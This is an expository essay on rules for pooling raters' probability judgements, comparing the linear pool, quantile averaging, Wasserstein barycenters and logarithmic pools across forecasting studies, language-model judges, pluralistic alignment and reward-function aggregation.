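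In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) tested the two rules on groups of neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. They pooled up to 40 networks at a time and used three types of network, whose forecasts took the form of standard curves, flexible quantile functions or histograms.

In a simulation with normally distributed errors, the networks that produced bell curves were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the average network's CRPS and that of the best possible forecast, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. In another simulation, the errors were lopsided, so bell curves were the wrong shape, and the linear pool scored better for the networks that produced them. Both rules improved these networks' scores, but neither fixed their poor calibration.

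Quantile averaging beat the linear pool on real forecasts of wind gusts over Germany for all three types of network. The best version also shifted and stretched the pooled distribution, using corrections learned from past data. Most of the benefit of pooling came from the first ten networks, and adding more than 20 helped little.

Schulz and Lerch caution that their preference for quantile averaging applies to copies of one model trained on the same data. If the forecasts come from different models or different data, a pooled distribution with several peaks may be more realistic, which favours the linear pool. Human raters differ in experience and values, so they are closer to the second case.

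Taylor and Meng's main test used forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths that many research teams submitted to a public hub. The forecasts covered 52 series: the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They came from 74 weeks, looked one to four weeks ahead, and were scored by an approximation to the CRPS. The table shows each method's percentage improvement over the linear pool, which is negative where the method did worse. The states and the District are split by total deaths into three groups of 17.

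| Method | Whole country | States with most deaths | Middle group | States with fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 5.5 | −8.6 | −2.2 | −4.9 |
| Angular averaging, fitted angle | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Median | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Linear pool without the extreme forecasts | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Quantile averaging did better than the linear pool for the country as a whole but worse in all three groups of states, and was 5% worse on average across the 52 series. It still did better at the highest quantiles.

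The median in the table, which is the Wasserstein median, beat the linear pool by 1.9% on average. Dropping the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before pooling linearly beat it by 2.8%. Limiting the influence of outlying teams therefore helped more than replacing the linear pool with quantile averaging. Outlying forecasts were probably poor ones in this setting, but it is much less safe to assume the same of outlying preferences.

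### Angular averaging and recalibration

Angular averaging combines the cumulative curves along a sloping line. The result's width varies with the line's angle, from that of quantile averaging (0°) to that of the linear pool (90°). In the COVID-19 test, the angles with the best past scores were most often between about 70° and 90°, though some were near 0°.

Fitting the angle improved on the linear pool by only about 1% on average. Fixing it at 67.5° gave a 1.4% gain, but nobody could have known in advance that this was a good choice. At 45°, a natural default for someone with no past data, the gain was only 0.2%. Weighting the teams by past accuracy improved the ordinary linear pool by 2%, more than changing the angle did.

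Another remedy is to keep the linear pool and correct its calibration afterwards. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) replace the pool's cumulative probability $F(y)$ with $\tau(F(y))$, where $\tau$ is an increasing function learned from past forecasts and outcomes. If too many outcomes have fallen near the middle of the pooled distribution, the correction narrows it. They tested this on exchange rates and US inflation, and accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were miscalibrated.

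A correction can also make the pooled forecast worse. In the COVID-19 data, an earlier method of this kind was 14.6% better than the linear pool for the whole country but 1.4% worse on average across all series. Recalibration and fitting an angle both need a record of outcomes, so neither can be used for judgements of taste.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

Dognin and colleagues called the barycenter a viable alternative to the usual averages, without claiming that it was better. They used it for captioning images, recognising categories from their attributes and giving images several labels. They wanted varied captions, and valued the barycenter partly because it spread probability over related words. In forecasting, the case for the barycenter is the opposite, that it is narrower than the linear pool, so success at captioning is poor evidence about forecasting, and vice versa.

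They also give a guarantee of accuracy. If $\nu$ is the true distribution, $p_i$ are the models' distributions and $q$ is their barycenter, then

$$W_2^2(q,\nu) \le 4 \sum_i w_i\, W_2^2(p_i,\nu)$$

The linear pool has a stronger guarantee, without the factor of 4. Blending the optimal transport plans from each model's distribution to $\nu$, in proportion to the weights, gives a valid plan from the linear pool to $\nu$. The mean squared distance under this plan is the weighted average of the models' mean squared distances. On a single scale, the barycenter matches this guarantee, because the squared error of an average of quantiles is at most the average squared error. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the barycenter to the linear pool.

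The experiment by Collins and colleagues on soft labels from crowds compared asking people for probabilities with asking them for single labels. It supports collecting richer judgements but doesn't show which rule to use to combine them.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, do compare pooling rules, though the judges are six small language models rather than people. Each judge gives probabilities for the possible scores of a text. JudgeMoE uses a small neural network to decide how much weight each judge deserves for each text, then combines the distributions with a version of the logarithmic pool:

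$$q(k) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i \log\big(p_i(k)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents an outright veto. Setting $T$ to 0.7 makes the pool sharper than the ordinary logarithmic pool. The system's final answer is the mean of the pooled distribution.

The main test covered summaries, dialogue, explanations, helpfulness and translation, each on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

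| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.304 |
| Logarithmic pool, unequal fixed weights | 0.341 |
| Best single judge for each test | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

The gain over equal weights was statistically significant, but the gains over the best single judge and fixed weights were not. With six more tests included, the gain over the best single judge became significant, but the gain over fixed weights remained insignificant.

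A separate experiment compared the logarithmic pool with the linear pool, using learned weights for both. With JudgeMoE's network design, the correlation was 0.407 for the logarithmic pool and 0.383 for the linear pool. With a simpler design, the correlations were 0.375 and 0.362. None of the rules uses transport. Adding a barycenter would probably tell us little, because the test uses only the mean of the pooled distribution. With the same weights, the barycenter and the linear pool have the same mean, so they would get the same correlation unless the sharpening step changed one of the means.

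The logarithmic pool also failed badly on translations scored from 1 to 5, where the equally weighted pool had a correlation of 0.002, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. One of the six judges tended to rank translations in the wrong order, and when it gave a score a near-zero probability, the pooled probability could also fall close to zero, whatever the other judges gave. Keeping only the two most useful judges and retraining the system raised the correlation to 0.165.

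Liu and colleagues compared the judges with a single human score per item and did not study disagreement among human annotators. Their results therefore show how well a pool predicts one score, but a developer can't use them to judge whether it represents a divided group fairly.

### What would count as the right answer?

A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, but no later event reveals how good a poem was. We can instead test how well a pooled distribution predicts the score another person would give, though this changes which rule we should expect to perform better.

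Forecasters predicting the same event often disagree because they lack information, and including that disagreement in the pooled distribution can make the forecast too wide. But when we predict the score of a randomly chosen person, differences between people are part of the prediction. In the large-panel model, that person's score follows the linear pool exactly, and the barycenter's central 90% range would contain it only about 64% of the time. The main argument for quantile averaging in forecasting therefore doesn't apply here.

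The test evidence applies better when raters are estimating a fact, such as how many errors an answer contains. Their judgements are then forecasts of what a careful check would find, and the right width for the pooled distribution depends on how overconfident the raters are. No such check exists for a compromise between tastes, so a developer has to say what the compromise is for before anyone can test it.

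### The measure can choose the winner

If a test scores a pooled distribution by its average distance from the raters' distributions, the choice of distance can determine which pooling rule scores best, regardless of the data, because each rule is optimal under some distance. The barycenter minimizes average squared W2 by definition, and the linear pool is optimal under Krüger's family of distances, which includes the one associated with the CRPS.

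The following results are for two raters, one certain of a 1 and the other certain of a 5:

| Average over the two raters | Linear pool | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|
| Squared W2 distance | 8 | 4 |
| W1 distance | 2 | 2 |
| Squared gap in cumulative probabilities, added over the scores | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.69 | infinite |

The first row favours the barycenter, the last two favour the linear pool, and W1 produces a tie.

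Holding back some ratings for testing doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a held-out person gives a single score $v$. All of the pooled distribution $q$ then has to travel to $v$, so

$$W_2^2(q,v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \big(\mathrm{mean}(q)-v\big)^2$$

This measure penalises any spread in the pooled distribution $q$. A distribution with all its probability on the mean will always score better than a wider one with the same mean, even if half the population gives a 1 and the other half gives a 5. If we instead compare $q$ with the histogram of all the held-out scores, the linear pool will do better when the groups are large, because the histogram is a linear pool. Either rule can therefore do better under the same Wasserstein distance, depending on what $q$ is compared with.

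In Kohli's experiments with soft labels, vote shares, which are the linear pool of the votes, did better than majority labels, which are fixed-support barycenters if all the labels are equally far apart. But one of the two measures favoured the linear pool, because it was the divergence from the full histogram of votes, which that pool matches perfectly by construction.

### An experiment on human preferences

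None of these studies compares the barycenter with the linear pool on human preference data. Raban's study of anime ratings comes closest, but it uses a barycenter to convert people's ratings to a common scale, not to pool their judgements of one item.

In a direct test, 40 people could judge the same 200 answers, giving a probability for each score from 1 to 5. People should differ by at least two points on many of the answers, because otherwise the linear pool and the rounded barycenter will often be identical. The researchers would pool the judgements of 20 people chosen at random, using the linear pool, the logarithmic pool, the barycenter and the Wasserstein median. They would need to fix the ground cost, the rounding rule and how to treat zeros before seeing the results.

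The first measure would be how well each pool predicts the other 20 people's scores, as judged by the CRPS. The linear pool should do better on this measure, and the size of its lead would show how much accuracy a developer loses by using a barycenter. For some answers, the raters could also estimate the number of factual errors, which experts would then count. Comparing the pooled estimates with these counts would show whether the results from forecasting hold for people judging AI outputs.

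The most useful test would measure whether people accept the decisions that follow from each rule. For example, a developer might reject any answer with more than a 5% chance of a score of 1, and otherwise prefer the answer with the higher mean score. Researchers could find pairs of answers for which this policy makes different choices under the linear pool and the barycenter, then ask new people which choice is better for a group with the raters' views. If 55% favoured one rule's choices, about 800 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the study would need more, because repeated judgements by the same person or about the same pair are not independent.

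## Should disagreement be averaged into one distribution?

Averaging makes sense if raters are all imperfectly measuring the same thing, but much less sense if a developer needs to represent their differences. A developer who wants one answer that everyone can accept may need a third rule.

### Three uses for the same ratings

Suppose two raters judge how clearly an answer is written. They mean the same thing by clarity, but one is strict, with scores centred on 2, and the other is lenient, with scores centred on 4. A distribution around 3 is a natural estimate because strictness and leniency cancel. The linear pool would make the difference between the raters' habits look like uncertainty about the answer.

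If the aim is to represent a population, the model has to preserve the differences between raters. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways to do this. Overton pluralism covers the range of views people hold on a question, distributional pluralism reproduces how common each view is, and steerable pluralism follows a stated perspective on request. Most of the work they classified falls under the last two.

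They illustrate these aims with a question about car-free streets. Half of the people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. If we place these views at 0, 1 and 2, the fixed-support barycenter puts all its probability on expansion with exemptions. It covers only one of the three views and misplaces 70% of the probability. The linear pool reproduces all three shares. A set of reward functions, such as the pairwise calibrated ensembles of Halpern and colleagues, can also preserve separate views that a barycenter merges.

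Wu and Bodhwani add that estimating what people want is a different task from deciding how a system should act on it. A developer might accurately estimate the share of people who hold each view and then deliberately give more weight to a neglected one. That can be defensible, but the result is no longer an estimate of public opinion, and the developer should say so.

### The case against an outcome nobody chose

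The main objection to the barycenter has three premises:

1. If every rater gives an outcome zero probability, no rater supports it.
2. A pooled judgement should give no probability to an outcome that no rater supports.
3. The barycenter sometimes gives such an outcome all the probability.

The barycenter therefore sometimes misrepresents the group. The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. If one rater is certain of 1 and another is certain of 5, their equally weighted barycenter puts all its probability on 3. Restricting the barycenter to points on the rating scale doesn't prevent this, because 3 is on the scale.

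Koliander and colleagues call the principle behind the second premise zero preservation. It requires the pool to give an event zero probability if every rater does. The linear pool satisfies this principle, but so does the Wasserstein median when the number of equally weighted raters is odd. Accepting the objection therefore doesn't require adopting the linear pool.

The second premise is hard to deny when the zero probabilities reflect knowledge. If one rater is certain that the right dose of a drug is 5 mg, the dose for children, and another is certain that it is 50 mg, the dose for adults, the barycenter puts all its probability on 27.5 mg, which is wrong for both groups.

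The first premise is weaker. A rater who is certain that an answer deserves a 4 may not mind if it gets a 3. A rater's probabilities for which score is right don't show how much they would mind each wrong score. Choosing a ground cost means assuming how much they would mind, so the choice is a value judgement.

Supporters of the barycenter object that averaging two single-peaked distributions linearly may give two peaks, a shape that no individual has (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2026, *Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes*). The linear pool keeps the outcomes that people chose, while the barycenter keeps something closer to the shape of one person's judgement. Neither necessarily matches what any actual person thinks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of all training on averaged preferences,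 which serves an "average user" who may not exist.

### When is a compromise acceptable?

The usual reply to the objection is that people can accept an outcome that was nobody's first choice. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient Compromising*, work out when that is true for two people with opposite rankings of three options. In their example, one partner prefers Italian food to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the reverse order. Give each person a utility of 1 for the favourite and 0 for the last choice, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be their utilities for the middle option. Either extreme gives a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin between them. With equal weights, the compromise is therefore best when

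$$t_1 + t_2 > 1$$

The barycenter is computed without knowing $t_1$ and $t_2$, so we have to assume their values. If utility falls with the squared distance from a person's favourite, the midpoint gives each person 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, and the compromise has the highest total utility, at 1.5. If utility falls with plain distance, all the options tie, as refusing, hedging and complying did.

In an ordinal case, one rater might want a short answer and the other a long one, while each values a medium answer at 0.8. The barycenter falls on the medium answer. That is a good result here, even though neither rater asked for it, because both get more than the 0.5 they would expect from a coin toss between short and long.

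Now suppose they disagree about assisted dying. One wants the model to call it a right, and the other wants the model to call it always wrong. Both may think a statement that it is somewhat wrong is false, and each may value that statement at perhaps 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Either extreme would be better, as would an answer that sets out both views. Yet if we place the three statements at equal intervals on a scale, the barycenter is still the middle one.

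Someone may reject the compromise even when its total utility is above 1. If it gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, it has the highest total, but the second person would rather toss a coin.

If a developer asks people how much they value the middle option, anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to understate it. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule can both make honesty optimal and always choose the best option if the two utilities are private, independent and can take any value from 0 to 1. Their numerical results suggest that the best rules that make honesty optimal lose surprisingly little.

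Other proposals use rankings instead of utilities. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) studies a rule for two people that, under a regularity condition, picks an option that both place at least halfway up their rankings. No other option is better for one of them without being worse for the other. When their preferences are lopsided, the chosen option need not be the midpoint between their favourites.

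*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines the Habermas machine, an AI system that turns a group's opinions into a statement of common ground. In earlier experiments, minorities influenced the winning statement, but only on average. The paper proposes a guarantee for every group, called the proportional veto core. A subgroup can block an option if its members all prefer enough of the same alternatives to it, and larger subgroups need fewer alternatives. When two people choose a score from 1 to 5, either can block a score if they prefer at least three others to it. If their favourites are 1 and 5 and each prefers scores closer to their favourite, only 3 survives, which is also the barycenter. But if both rank 3 last, either can block it.

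Moral disagreements may have a middle ground, but finding it can take more than a measure of distance between judgements. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) gives an example in which one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another has the opposite preference. Both might agree that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. This compromise comes from looking at what the options contain, whereas averaging the two opposite verdicts would have produced only indifference.

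### Giving each answer its share

A model could give different answers in proportion to their support instead of looking for a compromise. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this population-proportional alignment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They begin with two answers, one of which is preferred by barely more than half of people. A model trained only to maximise the fitted reward always gives that answer, but if a few people change their minds, it always gives the other.

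Let $w_k$ be the share of people whose favourite is answer $k$, and $\pi_k$ the probability that the model gives it. Kim and colleagues require

$$\pi_k \ge \alpha\, w_k$$

for every answer, with $\alpha$ as close to 1 as possible. Drawing a person at random and using their favourite achieves $\alpha = 1$. This is the linear pool of first choices, but pairwise vote shares don't reveal what people's first choices are.

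Vote shares do set a limit, however. Everyone whose favourite is $k$ prefers it to every rival, so $w_k$ can't exceed $u_k$, the smallest vote share that $k$ gets against any rival. The proposed rule sets each answer's probability in proportion to this limit:

$$\pi_k = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

This gives the exact shares when there are two answers, but not always when there are three. In the earlier population where half of the people rank the answers *abc* and half *cba*, each $u_k$ is 1/2, so each answer gets a probability of 1/3. The favourites, *a* and *c*, each get two thirds of their fair share, and *b* gets a third of the probability although it is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$, which is two thirds here.

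The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. A group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, though this limit is still 60% for a group with a 20% share.

The proportional rule makes less popular choices than standard reward learning does. Kim and colleagues tested both on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under the proportional rule, every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas under reward learning some people's favourites got nothing. But the proportional rule's picks beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward learning. A setting in the rule lets developers adjust the balance between proportionality and popularity. The tests on language models used simulated people and judgements from GPT-4.1, so they are not evidence about human raters.

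Giving each answer in proportion to its support avoids bland compromises, but in an evenly divided population everyone will get the answer they dislike half the time. It is also a bad rule for dangerous requests. If 5% of people want a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model should not do so 5% of the time.

### The utility of an average

Huang and colleagues study how to choose treatments when each patient's outcome is a distribution, such as glucose levels over a day. They combine the patients' distributions into a barycenter and choose the policy whose barycenter has the highest utility. They stress that this differs from choosing the policy with the highest average utility across patients.

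In their example, half of the people have an outcome of 0 and half have an outcome of 2. The barycenter is certain of 1. Let the utility of a distribution be minus the squared gap between its mean and 1:

| | Utility |
|---|---|
| The barycenter, certain of 1 | 0 |
| Each person certain of 0 | −1 |
| Each person certain of 2 | −1 |
| Average over people | −1 |

If 1 is a healthy glucose level, the barycenter gets a perfect score although everyone is ill.

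Switching to the linear pool doesn't solve this by itself, because the linear pool also has a mean of 1, so its utility here is also 0. Switching helps only if the utility is an expected value over outcomes, such as minus the average squared gap between each outcome and 1. The linear pool's utility is then −1, the same as the average over people, while the barycenter's is still 0. So a developer who cares about how each person fares has to choose both a pooling rule and a utility that reflect this, or average people's utilities directly instead of pooling.

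The barycenter's score would be correct if 0 and 2 were faulty readings of a single quantity whose true value is 1. The errors would then cancel, and nobody would have an outcome of 0 or 2.

Huang and colleagues prove that learning a policy for the barycenter is statistically about as easy as learning one for ordinary single-number outcomes. The learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of people in the data. This makes the criterion practical, but it isn't a reason to prefer it.

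### Barycenters of reward functions

Developers could also pool the reward functions learned from different people. In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) pool reward functions for simulated robots. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and the federated version combines what several robots have learned without the robots sharing their data.

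A reward function isn't a probability distribution, so they have to convert it into one. They list the reward for every combination of situation and action, add a constant to make all the rewards positive, and divide by the total. They then compute an entropically regularised barycenter and convert the result back into a reward function.

This changes what the numbers mean. Each "probability" is now a share of the total reward and has nothing to do with uncertainty. The table applies the conversion to two answers with Bradley–Terry rewards:

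| Rewards | Constant added | Shares | Chance that a rater prefers the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 33% and 67% | 73% |
| 0 and 1 | 9 | 47% and 53% | 73% |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 33% and 67% | 98% |

The first two rows represent the same preferences, because adding a constant to all Bradley–Terry rewards doesn't change any choices, but their shares differ. The first and third rows have identical shares even though the preferences differ greatly in strength. A barycenter of such shares therefore depends on an arbitrary constant and may not reflect how strongly people feel.

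Transport also moves reward from one place to another. Moving it to the middle is sensible when two robots are looking for the same charging point and their estimates err in opposite directions. But if one person wants to go left and another right, the middle is straight ahead, which neither of them wants.

Millard and Baheri assume that a single true reward exists and that each robot's estimate is close to it. Their theorem bounds the barycenter's error by a constant times the square root of the average estimation error. It doesn't compare the barycenter with averaging the robots' parameters, although they say it proves that the barycenter is more faithful. In their linear setting, averaging parameters is the same as averaging rewards, and the error of an average is at most the average error. For small errors, that is a much tighter bound than the theorem's.

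The experiments are more favourable. In mazes that the robots had not seen, the barycenter reached the goal in 80% to 83% of runs, depending on the maze's size, compared with 75% to 78% for parameter averaging, though results varied widely. The barycenter also did better when half the robots had trained for less time. But its memory use grows with the square of the number of grid points, and where this forced the researchers to use a coarse grid, it did noticeably worse than averaging. All the robots had the same goal, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle people who want different things.

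### Between one distribution and many

A developer can divide the raters into clusters and take one barycenter per cluster. Suppose ten raters are each certain of a score, with three choosing 1, three choosing 2, two choosing 4 and two choosing 5. A single barycenter for all ten puts all its probability on 2.7. Two clusters give barycenters at 1.5 and 4.5, with weights of 60% and 40%. On a single scale, the Fréchet variance splits exactly into a part within clusters and a part between them, here 0.25 and 2.16. The difference between the clusters accounts for about 90% of the disagreement.

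As with clusters of rankings, using one cluster per rater gives the linear pool. Clustering works best if preferences form separate groups, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues they do. Each cluster needs a weight that matches its share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that if every cluster counts equally, splitting one view into two clusters gives it more influence even though no one has changed their mind. They add that a cluster that predicts choices well may not be a real social group, and recommend checking whether it reappears in new samples of the data.

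Three to five raters per item are too few to cluster item by item, so a developer would have to group people by their judgements across many items. Using a separate model for each group also has risks. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) say that no one has yet solved how to protect minority values without causing unstable over-personalisation or making one subgroup's model easier to manipulate.

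It is simpler to keep one barycenter and report its Fréchet variance, which restores the spread that the barycenter removes from the linear pool. This warns readers that raters disagree, but not how. Consider two panels of eight raters, each certain of a score:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | one 1, six 3s, one 5 | four 2s, four 4s |
| Barycenter | certain of 3 | certain of 3 |
| Fréchet variance | 1 | 1 |
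| Raters who chose 3 | 75% | 0% |

Only the last row shows that the 3 has wide support in one panel and none in the other. A developer who publishes a barycenter should therefore also publish the share of raters who gave its recommended outcome any probability. If that share is near zero, the developer should ask the raters whether they would accept the compromise before treating it as the group's view.
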